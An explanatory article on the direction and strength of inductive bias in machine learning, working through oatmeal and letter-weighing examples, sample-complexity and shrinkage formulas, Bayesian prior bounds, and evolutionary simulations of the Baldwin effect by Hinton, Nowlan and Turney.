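# The strength and direction of inductive bias: when a strong prior helps a learner and when it hurts

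## What are the direction and the strength of an inductive bias?

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything other than the training data that determines which generalisation a learner chooses. A learner is any procedure that takes in examples and returns a rule, such as a program that goes through thousands of labelled emails and then sorts new ones into spam and not spam. Many rules fit every email so far but disagree about the next one, so the examples alone can't determine which rule the learner chooses. The bias that does may be a deliberate assumption, an accident of how the program searches, or a leftover from earlier training. Its direction is which answers or rules it favours, and its strength is how tightly it narrows the choice, or how much contrary evidence it takes to overrule it. A strong bias lets a learner manage with few examples if its direction is right, but if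 its direction is wrong, it produces errors that more data will correct slowly or never.

The usual definition comes from Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote a short technical report at Rutgers University in 1980, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote it: a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", leaving aside plain agreement with the examples. Mitchell's later textbook has a more logical version, in which the bias consists of the assumptions one would have to add to the data to turn the learner's predictions into deductions. The online essay *Inductive Bias* illustrates this with swans. A program sees one white swan and predicts that the next will be white. Nothing in logic licenses that, unless one adds the premise that all swans have the same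 colour, and the added premise is the bias. (It works well in Europe and badly in Australia.)

### Why a learner needs a bias

Mitchell also argues in his report that a learner without any bias cannot generalise at all. An example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, helps show why. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, is bright in colour, and reeks. Three features give 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule has to label each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. One of them is the true one, called the target function. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can choose from, and for a learner with no bias that set contains all 256.

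Suppose the learner has now tasted five of the eight kinds. Those five labels are fixed, the other three are free, and 2³ = 8 functions still fit everything it knows. Here they are, with T for tasty and N for not:

| Untasted bowl | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | T | T | T | T | N | N | N | N |
| Second | T | T | N | N | T | T | N | N |
| Third | T | N | T | N | T | N | T | N |

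In every row, the eight functions split four to four. Tasting a sixth bowl leaves four functions, which split two to two on each remaining bowl. So the learner can find out about a bowl only by tasting it. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) refers to this when it credits Mitchell with a proof that unbiased learners cannot do better than memorise.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count for any number of inputs and outputs. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible answer at any unseen input. Learning the bias from past problems still requires some preference at the start, because the same count applies to whole problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by treating each past problem as a single example and the next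 problem as the unseen case. Each possible next function then appears in equally many of the possible continuations of the record.

### Correctness and strength

Now the oatmeal learner has a bias: it may choose only rules that look at one feature or at none. That leaves eight rules: "always tasty", "never tasty", and two for each feature. In this example, the true rule is "tasty if hot". The learner tries a hot, bright, reeking bowl and likes it, and four rules still fit. It likes a hot, dull, odourless one too, which leaves "always tasty" and "tasty if hot". It dislikes a cold, bright, odourless one, which leaves only "tasty if hot". After these three bowls, the learner predicts the other five correctly.

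If the truth were slightly different, and a bowl were tasty when it is hot or when it is both bright and reeking, the same three bowls would get the same three labels. The learner would arrive at the same rule, which would now be wrong about the cold, bright, reeking bowl. Worse, once it tasted that bowl, none of its eight rules would fit all four bowls, and it would have no other rules to try.

In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982), Paul Utgoff and his Rutgers colleague Mitchell call a bias appropriate to the extent that it leads to correct inferences, and strong to the extent that it leaves few hypotheses to consider. By 1986 Utgoff was calling these two properties correctness and strength. The one-feature bias is equally strong in both versions of the story, but correct only in the first. Utgoff and Mitchell also used the dead end as a diagnostic, because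 if the labels are right and no rule in the learner's language fits them, the bias must be wrong. Their example was a program that had to learn when a certain method solves the integral of a power of cosine. The answer involved odd powers, but the program's language had no term for "odd integer".

The strength of this sort of bias is easy to measure. Rendell (1986), in *A General Framework for Induction and a Study of Selective Induction*, subtracts the logarithm of the number of hypotheses after the restriction from the logarithm of the number before it. Restricting 256 oatmeal rules to 8 takes the total from 8 bits to 3, so the bias contributes 5 bits. In one of Rendell's own examples, objects have two attributes with eight values each, which makes 64 objects and 2⁶⁴ ways of dividing them into two classes. Allowing only classes that form a rectangle on the 8-by-8 grid leaves 1,296, so that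 restriction contributes about 54 bits before the learner sees any examples.

### Hard and soft bias

The one-feature learner failed because its bias excluded the true function. Rendell separated biases that exclude hypotheses from biases that only rank them by preference. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* reports these as "exclusive" and "preferential" biases, here called hard and soft. No amount of data can lead a learner to a function that a hard bias has excluded, but enough data can overrule a soft bias. The size of the hypothesis space is a poor measure of a soft bias's strength, because every function is still in the space. Turney proposes measuring it by the number of training examples needed to overcome the preference.

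A common way to express a soft bias is as a prior, a probability distribution over the hypotheses before any data come in. The oatmeal learner could keep all 256 rules but give the eight one-feature rules 90 per cent of the probability between them and spread the other 10 per cent evenly over the remaining 248. After the same three bowls, 32 rules still fit. One of these, "tasty if hot", now holds 90 per cent of the probability, so this learner predicts much as the hard-biased one did, but with less certainty. The next bowl is cold, bright and reeking, and it is delicious, which rules out "tasty if hot". Sixteen rules remain, including the true one, whereas the hard-biased learner has none left. But the sixteen are equally probable and split evenly on each of the four untasted bowls, so the learner can only guess. To keep generalising, it would need a prior that ranks the rules more finely,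 perhaps with two-feature rules ahead of three-feature ones.

A single bowl was enough to overturn the preference because no bowls in the example are mislabelled. When labels are unreliable, a soft bias can survive several contradictions. A hard bias is the limiting case, in which the prior on some functions is exactly zero. Evidence can never raise that probability, because updating multiplies it and the result is always zero.

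Recent writing on neural networks strongly favours soft biases. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since a learner can combine a very flexible hypothesis space with a preference for some solutions over others. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that in language models, the hard limits of a large network's hypothesis space matter less than the soft constraints inside it. This seems right for networks that can represent almost anything, if only because the hard limits exclude so little. But restrictions aren't always a mistake. In the first oatmeal story, the restriction did no harm and made the learner certain, while the prior left it 90 per cent confident.

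### Direction and correctness

The direction of a bias is a property of the learner, so one can describe it without knowing the task, but whether the bias is correct also depends on the task. In an example from Gordon and desJardins, a learner has to work out which toy blocks will stay put on a table. It has seen a small blue cube, which stayed put, and a small red sphere, which rolled off. A learner that prefers to generalise by shape concludes that cubes are stable, while one that prefers size and colour concludes that small blue things are. If both are then shown a small blue sphere, only the first correctly predicts that it will roll off. But if the task is instead to work out which blocks came out of a pot of blue paint, the same preference for shape is incorrect.

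The strength of an inductive bias also doesn't determine its direction. Ebtekar and colleagues take whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and three observations in which 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One hypothesis space contains all the straight lines, which makes 361 functions. A second contains every cubic that begins x³ − 4x², also 361 functions. Each space has exactly one member that passes through the three points, but the line predicts that 0 goes to 0 and the cubic predicts that 0 goes to 9. The second space was contrived, but by these counts the two biases are equally strong. If the truth is the cubic, the learner with the straight lines fails.

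According to Gordon and desJardins, Utgoff calls a bias on the hypothesis space correct if the space includes the target and incorrect otherwise. By that standard, the learner with all 256 oatmeal rules has a correct bias whatever the truth may be, yet it learns nothing. It is more useful to measure how far the direction of the bias agrees with the target function. Turney measures this as the share of cases on which the two match, in a simulation where direction and strength evolve separately.

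The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extend the oatmeal count to learners in general. Every learner does only as well as random guessing on cases outside its training set, when its score is averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight on each. This result depends on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that the cases seen carry no information about the others. On that assumption, as *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky just as likely as a blue one tomorrow. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems are a reason to see the world this way; how well a learner does depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. Real problems do seem to have a good deal in common, and *The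 No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that neural networks suit what they share. So learners can differ greatly in practice, though Wolpert cautions that knowing the weights are unequal is not enough to determine which learner to use. Without assuming equal weights, Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the more modest claim that for any fixed learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does well.

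### Where a bias can sit

An inductive bias can come from a model's architecture, its fixed layout. For example, a photo app that finds pictures of cats may run on a convolutional network, whose units each respond to a small patch of the image. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is mostly true in photographs. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives this as a standard example of a built-in assumption that is not an error.

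The training procedure is another source of inductive bias. A spam filter may train with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the model's internal numbers towards zero, so that no single word counts for much unless many emails support it. This is a soft bias because the filter can still learn a rule that relies entirely on the word "invoice", but needs more evidence to do so.

Inductive bias can also come from earlier data. A phone keyboard suggests sensible words on its first day because it has already learned from other people's messages. What it learned from them is part of its bias when it predicts the new owner's words. If the owner types an unusual surname often enough, the keyboard stops correcting it, and the number of repetitions needed is a fair measure of the bias's strength.

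### Other things called bias

In everyday talk about AI, bias usually means prejudice. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) treats every bias as a broken symmetry and classes racial and gender bias as unequal treatment of people in different groups. An inductive bias is unequal treatment of hypotheses, and every learner needs one. A hiring model that starts from a firm's past decisions may have picked up an expectation about women engineers that is both an inductive bias and a prejudice.

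Statisticians use "bias" to mean something different. Suppose a learner estimates a town's average temperature from one week of readings. A different week would give a different estimate. The statistical bias is the average of all those estimates minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the statistical bias. A strong inductive bias generally lowers the variance, and it doesn't have to raise the statistical bias in exchange, though people often assume it must. For example, a learner that ignores its readings and always answers 15 degrees has the strongest possible inductive bias and zero variance. Its statistical bias is 10 degrees if the town's true average is 5 degrees, but zero if the true average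 is 15.

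## When does a prior guess reduce error, and when does it add error?

A prior guess reduces error when its distance from the truth is small relative to the noise in the data. A guess that is far from the truth can still help if the learner gives it little enough weight, but it adds error if the learner gives it too much. One can calculate when a guess starts to add error in three simple cases: a learner that rules out some functions, a learner that averages a guess with its data, and a learner that spreads probability over rival hypotheses.

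### Ruling functions out

If the oatmeal learner has ten yes/no features instead of three, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of bowl and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A common restriction allows only conjunctions, which are rules like "tasty if hot and not salty". In a conjunction, each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so ten features make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions.

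Suppose the bowls arrive at random and the learner picks any rule in its hypothesis space that fits all of them. The risk is that it picks a bad rule that has fitted so far by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about at least a fraction ε of the bowls that come up. Each random bowl has at least that chance of exposing it, so a bad rule survives m bowls with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). If the hypothesis space H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To bring this chance down to δ, it is enough to have

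m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* credit the theorem to the computer scientist David Haussler.

For an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 59,049 is about 11 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 140 bowls are enough for the learner that considers only conjunctions. For the learner that considers all functions, ln|H| is about 710 and the bound is about 7,130, or seven times the number of different bowls. If all bowls are equally common, that many random draws would miss only about one of the 1,024 kinds. The bound is higher than necessary here. About 2,500 draws would be enough, because by then the learner would very probably have tasted nine in ten kinds, though it would still be memorising them.

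Each of Rendell's bits of bias halves the hypothesis space, which lowers the bound by (ln 2)/ε examples, or about seven when ε is 0.1. The restriction to conjunctions provides about 1,008 bits, so it lowers the bound by about 7,000 examples.

The theorem assumes that the target function is in H, that the labels are correct, and that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the cases the learner will face later. It makes no assumption about which inputs are common and which are rare. But the number of examples needed depends heavily on how they are chosen. A teacher who knew the right conjunction could convey it with 11 bowls, one tasty and ten that each change a single feature of the tasty one to show whether that feature matters.

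Counting hypotheses doesn't work when there are infinitely many, as with all the intervals on a scale of sizes. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) instead measures the strength of a bias by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Intervals can label two sizes in all four ways, but no interval includes a small object and a large one without also including a medium one, so their dimension is 2. A lower dimension means a stronger bias, and the learner then needs fewer examples.

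Haussler also found that a stronger bias may require more computing time. With 1,000 features, the bound on the number of examples needed is about 11,000 for all conjunctions, but about 175 for conjunctions with at most two conditions. So if the true conjunction is probably short, looking for the shortest one that fits is likely to reduce the data needed. This search is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. As a compromise, Haussler used a greedy search that repeatedly adds the condition that eliminates the most negative examples. It may find a slightly longer conjunction, and it needs somewhat more data.

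### When the truth is outside the hypothesis space

Now suppose that a bowl is tasty when it has both of the first two features or neither, and that all 1,024 kinds are equally common. The best conjunction, "tasty if it has both", is wrong about every bowl that has neither, which is a quarter of them. The learner with conjunctions will therefore never get its error below 25 per cent, while the learner with all functions gets below 10 per cent after about 2,500 bowls.

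Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, splits a learner's error into approximation error and estimation error. The approximation error is the error of the best hypothesis in the space, which is 25 per cent here. The estimation error is the error the learner adds by failing to find that hypothesis. More data reduce only the estimation error. A network built to treat left and right alike also has an error that more data cannot remove if the answer depends on telling left from right.

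The guarantee also gets weaker. Before long no conjunction fits all the data, so the learner has to settle for the one with the fewest mistakes. The slides give the number of examples for this case as

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

which is about 700 for the conjunctions. With that many examples, the learner can be 95 per cent confident that the true error of its chosen rule is at most 0.1 above the rule's error on the training examples. It has no guarantee that either error is low.

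This is still useful because, as Sterkenburg points out, a poor hypothesis space will probably show up as a high training error. Here the learner would still misclassify about a quarter of the training bowls. Utgoff and Mitchell's diagnostic used the same clue, but they could assume that the labels were right. If someone had mislabelled a quarter of the bowls at random, even a learner with a correct bias would have about the same training error.

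### A guess that counts as extra observations

A soft bias has no such floor. Suppose someone weighs a letter on an unreliable scale, and the readings scatter around the true weight with variance s². The average of n readings has a mean squared error of s²/n. Before weighing the letter, the person also guessed its weight, and the guess is off by D. They decide to treat the guess as if it were k extra readings that all came out at the guessed weight:

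estimate = (n × average reading + k × guess) / (n + k)

The number k is the strength of the bias, measured in pseudo-observations, and it need not be a whole number. When k = 0 the guess has no influence, and when k = n it has as much weight as all n real readings together.

The error formula takes two steps. The real average now has a weight of n/(n + k), so the variance of the estimate is the old variance times the square of that, or ns²/(n + k)². The guess has a weight of k/(n + k), so the estimate is off on average by kD/(n + k), which is its statistical bias. Squaring the bias and adding the variance gives

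mean squared error = (ns² + k²D²) / (n + k)²

The formula assumes that the readings are independent, are right on average, and all have the same variance. They don't have to follow a bell curve.

Here are some values for ten readings with s = 1 gram:

| Strength k | Guess off by D | Variance | Squared statistical bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
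| 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.0875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

At k = 10, a perfect guess cuts the error to a quarter. The person would need 30 more readings to get the same result by weighing, even though the guess counts as only ten, because real readings are noisy. If the guess is off by a gram, k = 10 nearly triples the error, but k = 1 still reduces it slightly.

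### How wrong the guess can be

The guess helps when the mean squared error is below s²/n. Multiplying out this inequality and cancelling leaves

D² < s²(1/n + 2/k)

With ten readings, the guess can be off by up to 0.55 grams before it adds error when k = 10, and by up to 1.45 grams when k = 1.

Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, discuss the same condition in different notation, taking it from a 1994 study by Samaniego and Reneau. They infer that a guess helps at any strength if D² is below s²/n, which means that the guess is closer to the truth than the average of the readings typically is. They also infer that any guess, however bad, helps if it is weak enough. For example, a guess that is three standard errors off (0.95 grams here) still improves the estimate as long as the data have more than 80 per cent of the weight,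 which with ten readings means a k below 2.5. They conclude that a guess does harm only if the person is both "misguided" and "stubborn".

The benefit described in the second consequence can be very small. A guess that is 10 grams off can reduce the error by at most about a tenth of one per cent, and only if it is given the weight of a hundredth of a reading. At k = 10, the same guess would raise the error from 0.1 to about 25. A guess can add any amount of error but can remove no more than the original amount.

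To find the best strength, one sets the derivative of the error with respect to k to zero. The result is

k = s²/D²

and n has dropped out. This may seem odd, since one would expect to trust a guess less when there are more data. But the guess already loses influence as readings accumulate, because its weight is k/(n + k). What k has to settle is how the guess compares with a single reading. A reading has an expected squared error of s² and the guess has a squared error of D², so a guess that is half a standard deviation out deserves to count as four readings. At the best strength, the mean squared error is exactly s²/(n + k), so the guess is worth as much as k real readings. With ten readings and D = 0.5, that means an error of 1/14, or 0.071, instead of the 0.0875 at k = 10.

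The choice of k need not be exact, because the guess still helps at twice the best k, and sometimes well beyond that. With ten readings and D = 1, the best k is 1 and the guess helps for k up to 2.2. With D = 0.5, the best k is 4 and the guess helps for k up to about 13. A person who knew D would correct the guess, so in practice they have to choose k by other means, such as trying several values on held-out data.

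### How the harm fades

Someone who keeps k = 10 for a guess that is one gram off will pay for it, but less and less as the readings come in:

| Readings n | Error without the guess | Error with the guess | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.835 | 17% lower |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 175% higher |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0165 | 65% higher |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00108 | 8% higher |

With a single reading, even this guess reduces error, because the reading is just as unreliable and the average of the two is more accurate than either. From the second reading on, the guess adds error, though after 1,000 readings it adds very little.

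As k grows without limit, the soft bias turns into a hard one. The estimate is always the guess and the error is always D², as with the learner that answered 15 degrees whatever its thermometer showed. If D is small, this can work well until there are many readings. A fixed answer that is off by 0.1 grams has a squared error of 0.01, and it takes 100 readings for their average to match that.

### What a pseudo-observation is worth

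In Bayesian terms, the guess is the centre of a normal prior, and k is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. A prior with the same variance as a single reading counts as one reading, and a prior with a quarter of that variance counts as four. This count is the prior's nominal size. In *Being an informed Bayesian*, Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) measured how many extra observations such priors are actually worth. In one simulation, the true mean was 1, the noise variance was 1 and the prior had a nominal size of four. A prior centred on exactly 1 was worth about six observations. One centred on 1.5 was worth four, matching its nominal size, and four is also the best strength for a guess that is off by 0.5. One centred on 3 cancelled about nine of the first 20 real observations.

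Their measure adds the learner's stated variance to its squared error, so a prior can improve the score by making the learner more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. The prior centred on 3 looks worse on squared error alone. With 20 observations, the formula above gives an error of 0.146 with this prior and 0.05 without one. Even seven observations without a prior would give an error slightly below 0.146.

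Reimherr and colleagues also applied the method to the records of 55 patients, 18 of whom had a form of lupus that affects the kidneys. The model predicted the disease from antibody levels, with a prior that other statisticians had recommended as weakly informative. The prior carried about as much information as data from two to six patients, which seems weak enough.

*Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) stresses the difference between a prior's strength and its effect on a particular estimate. The effect can vary a lot from one sample to the next, even when k stays the same. If the ten readings happen to average exactly the guessed weight, the guess doesn't change the estimate, whether k is 1 or 1,000. If they average 2 grams away from it, a guess with k = 10 moves the estimate by 1 gram.

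### Many unknowns at once

Most learners estimate more than one number. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of many inputs while penalising the squares of the weights, much like the spam filter's weight decay. This amounts to guessing that every weight is zero, and the size of the penalty, λ, sets the strength of that guess. *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* gives the standard formula for this method's error, which is again a variance plus a squared bias, and traces it to Hoerl, Kennard and Theobald.

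The formula in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (2026) has one term for each independent direction in the data. Each term has the same form as the error for the letter, with n replaced by the amount of data in that direction and k replaced by λ. So the guess of zero has more influence in directions with less data.

The rule for the best strength also carries over. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proved that with d weights and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is d/τ², where τ² is the sum of the squares of the true weights. This penalty is one divided by the average squared distance between the weights and the guess of zero, and again doesn't depend on the number of observations. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and independent, normally distributed inputs on the same scale.

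If 100 weights are all 0.5, then τ² is 25 and the best penalty is 4, just as for a single guess that is off by 0.5. If half the weights are 0 and half are 0.71, the average square and the best penalty are the same, but the penalty is now a compromise between the two halves. If it were known which weights are 0, it would be better to fix those at 0 and use a penalty of 2 on the rest.

Dicker also considers the case where the weights vastly outnumber the observations. If a learner then knows only the overall size of the weights, no method has a lower worst-case error than estimating every weight as zero. To do better, the learner needs a more specific bias, such as the assumption that most of the weights are exactly zero.

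### Prior probability as a limit on losses

A Bayesian mixture is a learner that averages the predictions of many hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability. A common score for its predictions is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess, and infinite if the learner gave the outcome zero probability.

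Suppose the true hypothesis starts with prior probability w. The probability that the mixture gives to any whole sequence of outcomes is a sum with one term per hypothesis, and one of those terms is w times the probability under the true hypothesis. The sum can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a learner who knew the truth from the start by at most

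ln(1/w)

however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the same limit for the expected loss. Halving the prior probability of the truth adds only 0.69 to it, and a truth that starts at one in a million costs at most 13.8 in total.

The result assumes very little beyond the truth being among the hypotheses with a probability above zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) notes that the observations don't have to be independent and that the process behind them may change over time. When the outcomes follow a definite rule, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong answers add up to at most ln(1/w), even over an endless sequence, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

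The original oatmeal learner, with three features and 256 rules, shows what different priors cost. These are the total log losses once it has tasted all eight kinds of bowl:

| Prior | Truth: tasty if hot | Truth: tasty if hot, or if both bright and reeking |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 rules equally probable | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| 90% on the eight one-feature rules, 10% on the rest | 2.19 | 7.82 |
| Only the eight one-feature rules, equally probable | 2.08 | infinite |

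In this example the losses are exactly ln(1/w), because only one rule fits all eight bowls. With equal probabilities, the learner guesses on every bowl and loses 0.69 each time. Compared with that, the soft bias reduces the total loss by 3.36 if it is correct and increases it by 2.27 if it is wrong. The hard bias, if correct, reduces the loss by only 0.11 more than the soft bias, which keeps 10 per cent of the probability for the other rules. That 10 per cent prevents an infinite loss if one of the other rules is the right one.

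*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that the limit also applies partway through learning, with the current probability of the truth in place of w. After three bowls, the soft-biased learner gives "tasty if hot" a probability of 90 per cent. If that rule is true, the learner can lose at most 0.11 more. If the more complicated rule is true, it can lose up to 5.74 more, and more than half of that comes from the cold, bright, reeking bowl, which it had given a 5 per cent chance of being tasty. On every other bowl it loses exactly as much as a learner with no bias.

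This bound is closely related to the one for hard biases. If a learner spreads its prior evenly over |H| hypotheses, each has a probability of 1/|H|, so ln(1/w) is ln|H|. This is about 11 for the 59,049 conjunctions and about 710 for all functions of ten features, which require a separate guess for each of the 1,024 bowls. Sterkenburg describes a learning rule that gives different hypothesis spaces different weights. A space with a lower weight needs more data for the same guarantee, but only in proportion to the logarithm of one over the weight.

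A prior probability of zero doesn't always lead to an infinite loss. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and a learner considers only a fair coin and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses allow heads and tails, so no flip causes an infinite loss. The learner eventually settles on the fair coin, which fits the flips better. From then on it loses an average of about 0.08 more per flip than someone who knows the truth, or about 82 over 1,000 flips, and the total keeps growing. If it had given the true coin a prior probability of one in a million, its total extra loss would never have exceeded 13.8.

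## What happens when direction and strength evolve separately?

In 1996, Turney ran a simulation in which evolution set both the direction and the strength of a learner's bias. Each simulated organism inherited a list of built-in answers and a separate list of numbers that determined how far it trusted those answers over its own experience. Average trust fell in the early generations, when about half the built-in answers were wrong, and rose again once nearly all of them were right.

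### The Baldwin effect

The simulation builds on an idea that James Mark Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn published independently in 1896. It explains how a complicated instinct could evolve in small steps, even though half an instinct seems useless. Baldwin proposed that an animal born with half an instinct can learn the rest. But learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so if the environment stays the same, animals born with more of the behaviour have an advantage. Over many generations, instinct may then replace learning. These two stages are together called the Baldwin effect.

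Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* gives the example of an animal that stretches its neck to reach high leaves. Its young inherit the ability to stretch, not the stretched neck that the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck would have expected. That ability keeps the population fed long enough for ordinary selection to produce longer necks. In machine learning terms, an animal that relies on instinct has a strong bias, and an animal that relies on experience has a weak one.

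### Twenty switches

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built the first computer model of the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each organism has 20 switches and gains an advantage only if all of them are closed. One gene controls each switch. A 1 fixes the switch closed, a 0 fixes it open, and a ? leaves it to learning, in which the organism tries random settings up to 1,000 times. Fitness ranges from 1 for an organism that never finds the right setting to 20 for one born with it, and is higher the sooner the organism finds it. Fitter organisms have more offspring, which inherit the genes but not the learned settings.

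Without the ? genes, only one genotype in about a million (2²⁰) has any advantage, and an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none. An organism with ten correct genes and ten ?s has to find one setting out of 1,024, and 1,000 tries give it a good chance. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack with a helper who calls out whenever the searcher is near it. They started with 1,000 organisms in which half the genes were ?s and the rest were split equally between 1s and 0s. After 50 generations the 0s had disappeared, but about 45 per cent of the genes were still ?s.

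Evolution can sometimes solve the problem without learning, although they reported that it never did and argued that mating would break up any solution it found. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, ran the task 100 times without ? genes, and in 14 runs the correct genotype took over the population within 150 generations. They calculated that a perfect organism in a large population leaves about two perfect offspring, because it mates so often that some matings leave the combination intact. Learning was still much faster. To match its speed, a population without learning needed about 100,000 organisms instead of 1,000, so one extra organism was equivalent to about ten guesses. But the advantage of learning depends on the numbers chosen. Santos and colleagues found that with 30 switches and still only 1,000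 guesses, even a huge population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, asked why so many ?s survived. In 20 runs of 500 generations each, between 6 and 20 per cent of the genes were still ?s at the end. One reason is that an organism with 15 correct genes and five ?s already has an expected fitness of 19.4, which leaves selection little to improve. The other reason is luck. Within ten generations of the first success, half or more of the population's genes typically came from that one organism, including any ?s it had, and chance differences in who reproduced then made some of these ?s permanent. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one gene ended up as a ? in every organism. So a population can stop short of the best strength because the remaining gain is small and one ancestor was lucky.

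### Separate genes for direction and strength

In the switch model, a ? has no direction, so a population can't strengthen a bias without also setting its direction. Turney instead gave each organism 32 direction genes, which each hold a built-in answer of 0 or 1, and 32 strength genes, which each hold a number from 0 to 1.

Each of the 32 possible combinations of five yes/no features has one correct answer. The organism first sees one training label for every combination, and each label has a probability p of being wrong. It then gives its own answer for all 32. When the training label and its built-in answer agree, the organism gives that answer. When they disagree, it gives the built-in answer with probability s, the value of the strength gene, and the training label otherwise. It therefore repeats its training labels at s = 0 and ignores them at s = 1.

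The test uses a fresh set of 32 labels with the same error rate, p. An organism that fails to match one or more of them has a fitness of 0, and an organism that matches them all has a fitness of (1 − p)⁻³². Even an organism with perfect instincts, meaning every direction right and every strength at 1, sometimes fails because some test labels are wrong. The value (1 − p)⁻³² makes that organism's average fitness exactly 1. An organism that relies entirely on its training is affected by errors in both the training and test labels, and its average fitness is 0.73 when p is 1 per cent.

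### Comparing two sources of error

This table gives the probability that the organism's answer for one combination differs from the true label:

| | Training label right | Training label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in answer right | 0 | 1 − s |
| Built-in answer wrong | s | 1 |

The training label is wrong with probability p. If the built-in answer is right, the probability of an error is therefore (1 − s)p, and if it is wrong, the probability is s(1 − p) + p. The appendix to Turney's paper contains equivalent expressions for the size of the statistical bias, which for a yes/no answer is the same as the probability of an error. If c is the chance that the built-in answer is right, the average of the two is

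expected error = p + s((1 − c) − p)

The first p is the error of an organism that accepts every training label. The rest is the change in error due to the bias. A stronger bias reduces error exactly when 1 − c, the chance that its direction is wrong, is smaller than p, the chance that a training label is wrong. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a bias whose direction is right 98 per cent of the time still increases error, and at full strength it doubles the error from 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

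This condition is stricter than the one for the letter, where any guess helped if it was weak enough. The organism can't average a yes and a no as it could two weights, so it has to follow one source or the other, and it does best by always following the more reliable one. The expected error is linear in s, so the best strength is 0 or 1, and anything in between mixes a better policy with a worse one.

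The more data the organism has, the more accurate its built-in answers must be to help. If it saw three independent labels for each combination and took the majority, its training would mislead it only 0.03 per cent of the time, so the built-in answers would have to be wrong less often than that. If it saw no labels and flipped a coin, p would effectively be a half, and any direction that was right more often than not would help.

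Fitness in the simulation depends on all 32 answers at once, but the same threshold applies at the start. For an organism with every strength at 0, a slight increase in all of them raises expected fitness only if the share of wrong directions is below the noise level p, which never exceeded 1 per cent. One wrong direction in 32 is 3.1 per cent, so relying equally on all the built-in answers would raise expected fitness only if all of them were right. With separate strength genes, an organism can rely on some answers and not others.

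### What evolved

Turney let 1,000 organisms with random genes evolve for 10,000 generations, at noise rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent. The first organism to pass the test appeared in generation 5. Strength fell at first, as the rule predicts, because half the directions were wrong and very few of the labels were. Average fitness passed 0.5 between generations 62 and 72. As the directions became reliable, strength began to rise. These are the averages over the last 1,000 generations, with the expected fitness of pure learning for comparison:

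| Noise rate | Strength | Fitness | Fitness of pure learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

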